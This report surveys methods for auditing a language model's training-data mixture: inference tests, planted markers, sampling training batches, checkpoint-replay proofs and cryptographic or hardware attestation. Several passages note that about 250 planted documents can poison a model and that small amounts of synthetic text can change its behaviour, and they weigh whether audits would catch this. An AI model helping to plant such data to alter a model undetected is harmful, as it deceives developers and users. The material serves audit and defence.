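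Methods for estimating what fraction of a dataset was used in training have usually required either extra models trained for comparison or real text known to be unused. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, generate synthetic unused examples instead. They report reliable estimates for large image generators, but their experiments don't show how well the method would work on language models.

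### Pooling weak signals

Dataset inference tests whether a whole collection was used in training, rather than testing each example separately. *Dataset Inference* (2021) introduced the idea and showed that, for a simple linear model, membership inference becomes less successful as the training set grows, while dataset inference does not.

In the version that Maini and colleagues developed for language models, the reviewer needs a suspect set, such as published chapters, and a comparison set of similar text that the developer could not have seen, such as unpublished drafts. The reviewer divides each set in two and runs many membership tests on the first halves. The reviewer then fits a simple statistical model that weights the tests according to how they help distinguish the suspect text from the comparison text. Finally, the reviewer uses this model to score the second halves and checks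 whether the average scores of the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

Maini and colleagues tested this method on Pythia, using text from each part of its training dataset, the Pile. With 1,000 passages, the method distinguished training text from unused text in every part, at a significance level of 0.1. It produced no false positives when both sets were unused. A level of 0.1 still allows a false positive in one of ten such tests, so a reviewer testing many publishers would want a stricter level.

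Banaei and colleagues found that pooling could work with far fewer documents in ideal conditions. With 13 matched pairs, their test would detect use four times out of five, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. It needed 14 pairs when the reference model had trained on Ai2's data in a different order, and 87 when the reference was the public checkpoint from before mid-training.

However, the comparison text must be very similar to the text being tested. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused arXiv papers with unused Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. About 90% of the tokens they had added to training came from other arXiv papers, which also made the model better at predicting arXiv papers it had not been trained on. This improvement was nearly twice as large as the additional improvement from training on a particular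 paper.

### Can these tests prove anything?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that ordinary membership tests can't provide convincing evidence against the developer of a commercial model. A reviewer would need to run the test on models trained in the same way without the disputed text to know its false-positive rate. Outsiders can't train such models because they don't know the rest of the training data, and retraining a large model would be far too expensive.

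Reviewers can substitute other unused texts, but Zhang and colleagues find problems with each kind. They discuss a proposal by Meeus and colleagues to compare arXiv papers from the month before a model's training cutoff with papers from the month after. This largely removes the date difference. But the developer may have downloaded its arXiv papers a year before the cutoff, in which case the test would compare two sets of papers that the developer never used.

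Unpublished drafts have a different problem, because other people write about the published version and not the drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A developer might exclude every Harry Potter book but train on Wikipedia's many pages about them. The model would then have a lower loss on the published text than on a version about Leo Osborne, and dataset inference could wrongly indicate that the developer had used the books.

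This argument is hard to rebut for closed models. Banaei and colleagues could measure their error rates only because Ai2 had released the data, code and checkpoints needed to repeat the training. A reviewer who had those materials would rarely need to infer which datasets the developer used.

### Planting markers in advance

Zhang and colleagues accept tests in which the owner of a text adds something random to it before publication. For example, a publisher could draw a nine-digit number at random and hide it in the code of a web page. A reviewer could later measure the model's loss on that number and on 999 others drawn in the same way. If the developer didn't use the page, the hidden number has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss.

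More generally, if the test flags the real marker when it ranks among the best *k* of *N* candidates, the false-positive rate is at most *k*/*N*. The reviewer can calculate this bound without retraining the model or knowing anything about its other data. The bound holds only if the publisher chose the marker at random and nobody copied it to other pages.

The true-positive rate may still be low. A model trained on a marker only once may not memorize enough of it for the test to detect, and a developer that removes repeated passages, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3, may delete the extra copies that would make the marker easier to detect. Markers also can't show whether a developer used books it collected before the publisher added markers to them.

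A publisher can instead watermark its writing by using a secret random key to favour certain words. A model trained on enough of this text will favour the same words, and a reviewer can count them in its output. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this works when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark, but few publishers could supply that much of a pre-training corpus.

They also accept extraction, in which a reviewer gets the model to reproduce a long and distinctive passage word for word. This is strong evidence when it succeeds, but it usually fails. Hayes and colleagues examined the training texts that their test had correctly identified with most confidence, and even the easiest of these to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts.

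### What access each test needs

Tests based on loss need the probability that the model assigns to each token. Reviewers can calculate these probabilities for a model they can download, but public interfaces to commercial models may not provide them. Maini and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, could obtain them during a dispute.

| Test | What the reviewer needs from the model | What else the reviewer needs |
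|---|---|---|
| Membership inference from loss | Token probabilities | Similar unused text, and preferably a reference model |
| Dataset inference | Token probabilities | Unused text from the same distribution |
| Random marker | Token probabilities | A marker planted before the developer collected the text |
| Watermark | Replies only | A large amount of text watermarked before publication |
| Extraction | Replies only | The original passage |

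Researchers have also adapted the first two tests to work through a public interface. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) proposes a membership test that uses only the model's replies, although it acknowledges that membership signals are hard to isolate in large models. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) does the same for whole datasets, but excludes cases where the developer used less than half of the texts.

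Post-training interferes less with this kind of test than with estimating a mixture from output. Banaei and colleagues put their model through Ai2's full post-training recipe and found that 89% of the average effect remained. A reviewer with token probabilities could therefore test the finished assistant, at least for text used in mid-training. Banaei and colleagues didn't test documents from the much longer first stage of pre-training.

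### Why a negative result proves little

A well-designed test can refute a claim that the developer used no books from publisher X, but the developer might still have obtained those books elsewhere. If the publisher had put a different marker in the copies it gave to each distributor, the marker could show which distributor's copies the developer used.

A negative result is much weaker evidence. In the example with 5,000 used documents, the test would leave 9,700 documents unflagged, including 4,750 that the developer had used. An unflagged document is still about 49% likely to have been in the training data, compared with 50% before the test.

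Counting flags across the whole collection doesn't rule out limited use either. If the developer had used 200 of the 10,000 documents, the reviewer would expect 108 flags instead of 100. A difference that small could easily arise by chance, so the reviewer would probably not detect that the developer's claim was false.

These tests also don't measure a category's weight. Suppose publisher X's books contain 1 billion tokens, and a test correctly shows that the developer used half of them in a run of 2 trillion tokens. That half would make up 0.025% of the training data if the model read it once and 0.2% if it read it eight times. The reviewer couldn't use either figure to check the declared 4% for all books, because the test doesn't cover books from other publishers. Adding up membership scores across every category doesn't solve this problem, as Luo and colleagues' tests on LLaMA showed.

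## Measuring the mixture in the developer's files

Reviewers with access to a developer's training files can measure the mixture directly by labeling a random sample of the text and counting how much falls into each category. This can test even a declared weight of 1%, which is too small for methods that infer the mixture from the model. The result depends on how the developer and reviewer define the categories, which files the reviewer samples and how accurately the reviewer labels the text.

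### Agreeing on definitions and a tolerance

Before anyone opens a file, the reviewer and the developer should write down what each category includes and how to settle doubtful cases. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) examined ten large datasets in *What's In My Big Data?* In two of them, the longest document was a 28-million-token encyclopaedia of the social sciences from a collection of books. It could be counted under either books or encyclopaedias.

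*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) shows how detailed the definitions need to be. Its system, WebOrganizer, assigns every web page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. Under its rules, a book excerpt about a first date belongs to the topic "social life" rather than "literature", and source code belongs to the format "documentation". The researchers merged comment sections with discussion forums because language models' choices between the two were uncertain.

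The definitions must also state whether a category describes where text came from or what it contains. If a developer declares its weights by source, the reviewer should test them against source records. *Manacá-1B* (2026) gives an example of suitable records for a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, whose developers stored each file of cleaned text with its source, a language tag for every document and a quality score. After this check, the reviewer can label the same sample by content to find out what kinds of text a category such as "web" contains.

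Both sides should also agree on a tolerance (the largest difference from the declared weight that still counts as a pass) before they see the results, because afterwards each side has a reason to prefer a different figure.

### Sampling what the model read

The reviewer should ask for the list of training batches, not just the prepared data. A batch is the group of text sequences that a model processes in one training step, and the list records every sequence in order, including repeats. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil model, gives 39.39 billion unique tokens for the prepared data but 50 billion tokens for training. A sample of the prepared data would understate the share of any source that the developer repeated more than the rest.

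To weight the sample by tokens, the reviewer picks token positions at random and labels the document around each one. For a run of 2 trillion tokens, a computer draws random numbers between 1 and 2 trillion. Every token is equally likely to be selected, so long documents and repeated ones count in proportion to the number of tokens they contributed to training. Batches store tokens as numbers, but the developer's tokenizer can turn them back into text. *TokenSmith* (2025) describes software for searching, inspecting and exporting data in this form.

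The reviewer should generate the random numbers, and only after the developer has handed over the complete list. Otherwise the developer could choose flattering passages or tidy the ones it knew the reviewer would read.

Each stage of training needs its own sample. If the reviewer took 10,000 draws from all of Olmo 3's training data, fewer than 200 would come from its 100 billion tokens of mid-training. With so few draws, the reviewer could measure the 20% of code in that stage only to within about six percentage points.

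The draws should also come from all parts of the run. If a reviewer saves time by taking 100 draws from each of 35 files, and text within a file has only a slight correlation of 0.05, those 3,500 draws give an estimate about as precise as 590 independent draws would.

### How many draws are enough?

For a category with share *p*, the number of independent draws needed to measure it to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is

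*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*².

Checking a declared weight of 10% to within one percentage point takes 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0001, or about 3,460 draws. The size of the corpus doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the sample, so the same number is enough for 50 billion tokens or 15 trillion.

The table applies the formula to the declaration of 80% web pages, 15% code, 4% books and 1% encyclopaedia. With four separate tests at 95% confidence, an honest developer could fail at least one up to 20% of the time. The last column uses 2.5 instead of 1.96, which reduces that risk to about 5%.

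| Category | Declared weight | Tolerance | Draws to test it alone | Draws to test all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 80% | 1 point | 6,150 | 10,000 |
| Code | 15% | 1 point | 4,900 | 7,970 |
| Books | 4% | 0.5 points | 5,900 | 9,600 |
| Encyclopaedia | 1% | 0.25 points | 6,090 | 9,900 |

With perfect labels, 10,000 draws would be enough to check the whole declaration. If the true share of code were 16%, the developer would still pass that test about half the time, but at 17% it would almost always fail. The sample would also show if the encyclopaedia share had fallen to 0.5% because engineers limited repetition. The reviewer should ask for weights to one decimal place, since a developer that rounds to whole percentages could report anything from 0.5% to 1.5% as "1%".

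To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a hidden component, a reviewer needs log(0.05) / log(1 − *p*) draws, where *p* is the chance that a single draw is an example. A component that makes up 0.1% of the tokens takes about 3,000 draws. Roughly 250 documents can poison a model. If they were hidden among 500 million, the reviewer would need to draw about 6 million documents to have the same chance of finding one. In a collection the size of Olmo 3's web data, it would take about 38 million.

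Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, tested sampling on real web text. They looked for what they call pollution, mainly phrases from pornography, gambling, gaming and video sites. Category shares estimated from a 0.25% sample had a relative error of 4.25% compared with shares from the full corpus, and took 1/148 of the computing time. However, the sample produced only 77% of the distinct tokens that the full corpus did, so sampling worked much better for estimating shares than for listing every token. They classified tokens the same way in both, so the 4.25% doesn't include classification mistakes.

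### Correcting for labelling errors

Those mistakes can matter more than sample size. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of the text in a category (its sensitivity) and correctly excludes 98% of everything else (its specificity). If the category's true share is 1%, the classifier finds 0.9 percentage points of it and wrongly adds 2% of the other 99%, or 1.98 points. The reviewer would read the share as about 2.9%.

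| True share | Share the classifier reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 4% | 5.5% |
| 15% | 15.2% |
| 80% | 72.4% |

At 15% the two kinds of error almost cancel out. At 80% the classifier misses far more text than it wrongly adds. The correction is

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the 1% category, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88, which is 1%. But the result depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 97.5%, the corrected share would be 0.4%, and if it were 98.5%, the share would be 1.6%. The reviewer could estimate the specificity by hand-labelling documents from outside the category, but would need about 3,000 documents to measure it to within half a percentage point and 75,000 to within a tenth of a point.

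For a small category, it takes less work to have people check what the classifier found. Out of 10,000 draws, it would assign about 290 to the encyclopaedia, and people could read them all and discard the 200 or so that don't belong. Dividing the remaining 90 or so by the sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of about 100 encyclopaedia draws, or 1% of the sample. An error in the sensitivity now has little effect, since the estimate would still be between 0.9% and 1.1% if the sensitivity were 85% or 95%.

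Wettig and colleagues' results suggest that these error rates are realistic. They trained small classifiers to copy labels from a large language model. On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the classifiers agreed with it on 93.5% of topics and 91.8% of formats. Agreement was 87.1% for the worst topic and 80.5% for the worst format. Accuracy on ordinary pages is probably lower, because the test excluded pages where the large model was less confident, and the large model also makes mistakes. Without the page's web address, agreement fell to 92.1% for topics and 88.9% for formats, so a developer that hides addresses from the reviewer also makes the labels less accurate.

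### What "web" turns out to contain

Even if every document is labelled correctly, the measured mixture can seem to contradict an honest declaration, because web pages contain code, stories and reference articles. Wettig and colleagues labelled 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text, then measured what two widely used quality filters would select from it.

| Format | Before quality filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
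|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Documentation, including source code | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

If the developer that declared 80% web pages had used the DCLM filter, creative writing from web pages alone, including short stories and chapters of novels, would make up about 4.3% of the whole mixture, more than the 4% declared for books. With the FineWeb-Edu filter, knowledge articles from the web would make up about 12% of the mixture, compared with the 1% declared for the encyclopaedia. Some of those articles could come from Wikipedia, because Wettig and colleagues didn't apply a filter that other developers use to remove sites such as Wikipedia and GitHub from web data so that they can add them separately.

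The contents of a category also change over time. Zhang and colleagues examined one Chinese Common Crawl release per year. Pollution made up 35% of the text they counted from the 2021 release, 63% from 2023, 38% from 2025 and 80% from 2026. They counted only tokens with at least three Chinese characters, so these aren't shares of all Chinese web text. Still, two developers who declared "Chinese web pages" could have started with very different material if they downloaded it a year apart, so the reviewer should record the date of each crawl.

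Machine-written text is harder to classify. A developer may list text it generated as synthetic but list machine-written pages from its crawls as web. Elazar and colleagues reported a high prevalence of synthetic text in the corpora they examined, all from 2023 or earlier. Language categories can hide it too. *Agaram 2.5B*'s developers limited machine-translated text, but most of the Tamil in Latin letters in their training data was still machine-produced. The reviewer should look for this text in the source records before relying on a detector, since a detector with 98% specificity would flag 2% of a corpus written entirely by people.

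### Searching the whole corpus

Reviewers who know what they are looking for can search all the text instead of sampling it. Elazar and colleagues built early tools for this that could count and search across 35 terabytes. They found that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's training data, were duplicates.

A more recent tool, *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), needs much less storage. Its index in effect sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it. This groups all occurrences of a phrase into one block, and the program can count them by finding the block's two ends. Compressed, the index takes up 44% as much space as the text. The researchers indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine, and could then count short phrases in under half a second. At about 4 bytes per token, Olmo 3's pre-training mixture would be about 24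 terabytes and take roughly 26 days to index on the same machine.

A reviewer could use such an index to look for a publisher's copyright notice or a set of test questions. Exact searches, like overlap checks, miss reworded text, but *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool that also finds similar phrases in a corpus of more than a trillion tokens. Its main tests used queries of up to ten tokens, so they don't show whether it could find a fully rewritten page. No search tool can help a reviewer find planted documents if the reviewer can't guess their wording.

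### Inspecting files without exposing them

The simplest way to protect a developer's secrets is to keep the files on its premises. Copyright lawsuits are the closest public examples. In September 2024, authors suing OpenAI agreed with the company on rules for inspecting its training data. Futurism reported that their representatives would work in a secure room at OpenAI's headquarters, on a computer without internet access, and that OpenAI had never let an outside party see the data before. According to Sterne Kessler's *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* (2025), parties in other cases have borrowed these rules. Such rules usually let reviewers take notes and request printouts, and may require them to sign a confidentiality agreement.

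Courts can go further and order a developer to produce its data. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes an order for an AI developer to produce a training dataset under a sealed security plan. In *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, a court told OpenAI to draw two simple random samples of its users' conversations, not its training data. The lawyers in these cases were looking for particular works, and the cases have not produced a public audit of a declared mixture. A regulator might have carried out such an audit in confidence.

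These cases also show how much an inspector depends on the developer's help. In July 2026, a group of publishers suing OpenAI asked a court to penalise the company, partly for allegedly misrepresenting its ability to search its training datasets (News Plaintiffs, 2026). An audit contract should therefore specify the search tools and computing power that the inspector will have.

A developer that doesn't want reviewers to read its text could let them send queries that return only totals. But a reviewer who asks for the number of draws from all news sites, and then from all except one newspaper, can subtract to find that newspaper's share, which the developer may want to keep secret. The developer could prevent this by limiting the number of queries and adding a small random number to each answer. An error of 10 in a sample of 10,000 would shift a share by 0.1 points, which hardly matters for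 code but is 40% of the 0.25-point tolerance for the encyclopaedia.

Alternatively, the reviewer could give the developer a classifier to run on the sample, and the developer would release only the totals. Wettig and colleagues' classifiers have only 140 million parameters, so running one on 10,000 documents would take very little compute. To check that the developer hadn't altered the labels, the reviewer could rerun the classifier on a random subset of the documents in the secure room and compare the results. If the developer had changed 5% of the labels, rechecking 60 documents would give the reviewer a 95% chance of finding at least one changed label. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still listed private third-party access to datasets as an unsolved problem.

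All these arrangements assume that the developer has provided the right files. In *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), the two sides disagreed both about producing certain datasets and about confirming that Google had used them. Even a reviewer who had measured a batch list perfectly would still need proof that the developer used that list to train the model.

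## Proving that the declared data produced the model

A developer could show the reviewer a batch list that it never used in training. For example, it might train the model on 45% code, declare 15%, and prepare a second list with 15% code for the inspection. Every document in the second list could be genuine, and the measured mixture would match the declaration.

The reviewer could settle the question by retraining the model from the list and comparing the results, but this would cost as much as the original run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. They propose a cheaper set of checks, called proof of training data, in which the reviewer tests every part of the run lightly and repeats only a few parts in full.

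### Proof of learning

The idea comes from research on model ownership. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a way for developers to show that they trained a model themselves and did not steal it. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used at each step. A reviewer picks some of the checkpoints, repeats the training that followed each one, and compares the result with the next checkpoint on record. A thief who has only the finished weights lacks this history, and Jia and colleagues argued that inventing one by working backwards would take at least as much computation as training the model.

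Other researchers have since shown that false proofs of learning can pass. Even a secure version wouldn't settle a dispute about data, because it only guards against people who want to use less computation than training requires. A developer hiding its real data has already trained the model and might do more computation to produce a convincing false record. Choi and colleagues therefore set the stricter goal of resisting any false record that a developer could feasibly compute.

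### Committing to the data and its order

The method depends on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a public formula calculates from files. Changing a single character in a file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Publishing a file's hash therefore commits the developer to that file, because anyone who later receives the file can check that it is the original.

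Before training, the developer hashes every document, joins these hashes to a random number of its choice, and hashes the result. The final hash is the seed from which a public program generates all the random choices for the run, including the model's starting weights, the order of the training documents, and which documents the developer holds back for testing.

If the developer later claims to have used a slightly different dataset, that dataset will produce a different seed, and therefore different starting weights and a different data order, so the checkpoints from the real run won't match the claim. This makes it hard for a developer to train first and find an acceptable dataset to declare afterwards. For mid-training, the developer can calculate a new seed from the new data and continue training.

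The developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, which divides the run into segments. After the run, the developer gives the reviewer the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The reviewer confirms that the starting weights and data order follow from the seed.

### Testing each checkpoint for a brief extra fit

A model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it, and this advantage fades as training continues. The reviewer can look for it by taking about 1% of the texts in each segment and measuring the loss on them at the checkpoints before and after. The extra improvement on a text *d* during segment *i* is

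Δ = [Lᵢ₋₁(*d*) − Lᵢ(*d*)] − [Vᵢ₋₁ − Vᵢ],

where L is the loss on the text and V is the average loss on the held-back documents. If the loss on a text falls from 3.10 to 3.02 while the average falls from 3.12 to 3.09, the extra improvement is 0.05.

This is a kind of membership inference, but the reviewer works under much better conditions than an outsider. The reviewer has checkpoints from immediately before and after the model was trained on the text, and only needs to find a pattern across many texts.

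To check the data order, the reviewer measures how much the model's predictions improve over a training segment, comparing the texts declared for that segment with texts from the whole run. If the developer didn't use the declared texts in that segment, predictions should improve by more than the overall median for only about half of them. In a sample of 1,000 declared texts, the count would rarely exceed 550 by chance, so a count of 600 would be strong evidence that the segment is genuine.

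The reviewer can also estimate how much of the declared text the developer skipped. The reviewer first finds the level of improvement that 10% of the held-back documents fall below. If the developer had skipped the whole segment, about 10% of its texts should fall below that level. If only 0.5% do, the developer skipped at most about 0.5/10, or 5%, of the segment.

Two further checks cover the whole training run. The reviewer measures how far the model's weights moved in each segment, since undeclared data may make them move unusually far, and checks that the loss on held-back documents changed smoothly. Any segment that looks odd goes on a list for retraining, along with some the reviewer picks at random.

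### What the experiments detected

Choi and colleagues tested the method on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. They also used published checkpoints from three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The extra fit was clearer in the larger models. In the smallest, it became faint towards the end of training, but in the largest, it was still visible in the last few checkpoints.

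The tests add about 1.3% to the compute used for training. For each segment, the reviewer takes four sets of loss measurements, each on 1% as many texts as the segment contains, and measuring a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text. Retraining one segment adds another 5.6% when there are only 18 segments, so more frequent checkpoints reduce the compute the method needs.

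The table gives the smallest change of each kind that the researchers tried. They detected every one, so these amounts aren't the limits of the method.

| Change to a segment | Model | Smallest amount tried | How the reviewer detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping declared text | GPT-2, 124 million | 5% | Extra-fit test on 1% of the texts |
| Adding code from GitHub | GPT-2, 124 million | 5% | Movement of the weights, then retraining |
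| Adding more text of the declared kind | Pythia, 70 million | 3% | Retraining |

Undeclared data added to training is harder to find than declared data left out of it. The extra-fit test can't detect added data, because the reviewer doesn't know which undeclared texts to test. Retraining can, but only if the reviewer picks a segment that contains the added data. In the GPT-2 run, 5% of a segment was about 25 million tokens, or 0.3% of the whole run.

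The omission test is also less exact than the table suggests. It didn't give a useful limit for the smallest Pythia model. For the largest, it still gave a reading of about 5% on a segment with nothing missing when the checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart, so the reviewer would have to retrain a suspicious segment before accusing anyone.

Choi and colleagues describe their checks as an initial proposal, not a mathematical proof. They acknowledge that the method can't yet detect small additions, such as a few copyrighted books or planted documents. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer doesn't know that data in advance. Their largest model had 1 billion parameters, and the extra fit might differ in a commercial model many times that size.

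### Why a repeated run doesn't match exactly

Even an honest retraining of a segment rarely gives exactly the same weights, because computers round the result of almost every calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

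Training involves vast numbers of sums like this. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for training, split each sum into parts and add them in an order that depends on the chip's design. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models on three types of GPU with the same data order and random seed. The models' weights drifted further apart as training continued.

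A reviewer therefore needs a tolerance. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the retrained and recorded checkpoints by the average distance the weights moved during the segment in the two runs. If the weights moved 10 units in each run and the checkpoints are 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. To set the tolerance, the reviewer can retrain the segment several times on the declared data and measure how much the results vary. If they differ by up to 3%, the reviewer might accept an error below 4%. But a developer could then use undeclared data undetected if its effect was smaller than the tolerance.

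Exact replay would remove this loophole. In Srivastava and colleagues' method, the developer trains at a higher numerical precision than it needs, rounds the results after each layer, and records which way it rounded in close cases. The reviewer copies those rounding decisions when repeating the training. This gave identical weights on all three types of GPU, both when training a 23-million-parameter image classifier and when fine-tuning a 117-million-parameter GPT-2. Compared with ordinary training, the developer's run took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

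The rounding records are large, however. For GPT-2, they took up at least 18 megabytes per 512-token training step. At that rate, a run of 2 trillion tokens would need about 70 petabytes, and a larger model would need more.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, avoid rounding records by making every type of hardware add numbers in the same fixed order. Their company, Gensyn, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model this way on 400 billion tokens and published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor, and the result should match to the last digit. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs, so a single H100 working at the same speed would need about 22 minutes.

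The order of OPEN-1B's documents also follows from its seed. Without training anything, a reviewer can therefore work out which documents each step used and compare the realised mixture with the declared one of 80% web pages, 12% code and 8% scientific and mathematical text. Replaying the steps then tests whether the documents identified for them produced the model. No single reviewer could easily replay all 80,957 steps, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few each. Any step that nobody has replayed could still have used undeclared data.

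### What replaying 1% of a run would catch

Suppose a developer commits to its batch list, trains a model in 10,000 segments and commits to the checkpoints. Only then does the reviewer choose 100 segments at random and replay them. If the developer used undeclared data in *s* segments, and a replay always reveals it, the chance that all 100 replays miss it is approximately

(1 − *s*/10,000)¹⁰⁰.

For a substitution touching 5% of the segments, this is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

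| Segments with undeclared data | Share of the run | Chance of escaping |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 36% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 99% |

A developer that tampered with only five segments would almost certainly escape detection. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the reviewer would have to replay about 45% of the run. If the developer had tampered with 500 segments, replaying 59 segments would give the same chance.

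Random replay can miss a few altered segments, but it is a good way to test category weights. Five segments contain too little text to change any category's weight by more than 0.05 percentage points. To raise code from a declared 15% to 25%, the developer would have to alter at least 1,177 segments, even if it filled each of them entirely with code, and its chance of escaping detection would be about four in a million if the reviewer replayed 1% of the run. Raising code by a single percentage point would take at least 118 altered segments, which would escape detection 30% of the time if the reviewer replayed 1% of the run and 3% of the time if the reviewer replayed 3%.

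These figures assume that a replay reveals any change, however small. If the developer spread the extra percentage point of code evenly, it would replace only about 1% of the text in each segment. That is less than the smallest addition Choi and colleagues tried, and its effect might fall within the reviewer's tolerance. A replay that could reproduce the training to the last digit would reveal the change in the first segment. For small changes to a mixture, exact replay may therefore be more useful than a larger number of approximate replays.

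Random replay is much less useful for detecting small amounts of data that change a model's behaviour. In a run of 2 trillion tokens, each of the 10,000 segments would hold 200 million. The 500 million tokens of synthetic documents that changed the behaviour of Tice and colleagues' models would fit into three segments, and random replay would miss all three 97% of the time. The 250 documents that can poison a model would fit into a single segment.

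Reviewers could improve their chances by focusing on the stages where a small amount of text has the largest effect. If mid-training covered 100 billion of the 2 trillion tokens, replaying all 500 of its segments would add 5% to the cost of training.

The developer also has to store every checkpoint from which a replay might start. For exact replay, each checkpoint must contain both the weights and the optimizer's running averages, which influence the next update. At the precision used for OPEN-1B, each checkpoint would be about 16 gigabytes, and the whole set about 13 terabytes. A model 20 times larger with 10,000 checkpoints would need about 3.2 petabytes.

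### Cryptographic proofs of training

All these methods require the developer to show someone its data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it lets one party convince another that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. A developer could commit to its data and starting weights, then give a reviewer a proof that each training step followed from the one before. The reviewer could check the proof without seeing the text.

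Such proofs currently take far too long to produce for a full pre-training run. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes proving every step of a large language model's training as impractical with current techniques. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) also states that general-purpose proof systems can't handle a calculation as large as training without significant optimisation. The table shows what several systems have achieved. The first three prove training steps, and the last two prove only what a finished model does.

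| System | What the developer proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| ZKAudit | One training step | Image classifier, 3.5 million | 328 seconds |
| zkDL | One training step | Eight-layer network, 10 million | Under 1 second |
| ZKTorch | One calculation by a trained model | GPT-J, 6 billion | 1,398 seconds |
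| zkLLMPoT | A trained model's loss on 512 tokens | Llama-style and similar models, up to 13 billion | 131 seconds |

Even zkDL's speed is less encouraging than it looks, because its training step used only 64 examples. A typical step for OPEN-1B covered 4.7 million tokens, and the model was 160 times larger. If a proof of zkDL's step took a full second, and the time grew in proportion to both the number of parameters and the amount of data, proving one step of OPEN-1B would take over four months. The comparison is rough, because the networks are built differently and a developer could spread the work over many machines, but OPEN-1B is a small model and its training still took 80,957 steps.

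Fine-tuning is a more realistic target, especially with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. *VeriLoRA* (2025) sets out proofs for every stage of a LoRA training step. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), Akgül, Borg and colleagues claim to prove each step in 17 to 31 seconds and to enforce quotas on how much data comes from each source. This would give a reviewer of category weights cryptographic proof of the fine-tuning mixture. But the claim comes from a preprint and needs independent confirmation, and the method does not cover pre-training.

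Liang and colleagues' own system leaves out the training data. The developer commits to a finished model, the reviewer chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. The 131 seconds is the sum of times from separate tests of the main operations, not the measured time for a complete proof. A working version could still help reviewers of closed models test whether a particular dataset was in the training data, because it would give them trustworthy losses without revealing the weights.

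### Hardware that signs a record

Specialised hardware offers another way to avoid handing over the data. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't alter. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses this key to sign a statement of which program it ran. If that program trained the model and hashed each batch, the signed record would link the batches to the resulting weights. The program could also count the tokens in each category, so that the reviewer received a signed record of the mixture instead of the text.

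Nvidia's H100 has a protected mode of this kind. Srivastava and colleagues say it slows training, but they don't say by how much or test a model this way. They also warn that the guarantees fail if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU, because the attacker could then sign false records. A large training run uses thousands of GPUs, and the developer usually has physical control of all of them. The reviewer would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

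Ordinary software signatures are much easier to produce than hardware signatures. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed claims that list a model's datasets, sampling policy, code and settings, and that are linked to the hash of the finished model file. Anyone who downloads the model can confirm who made the claims and that they refer to this exact file. But a developer could sign a false mixture as easily as an accurate one, although it would then be harder to deny having made the claims.

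### What the reviewer still has to trust

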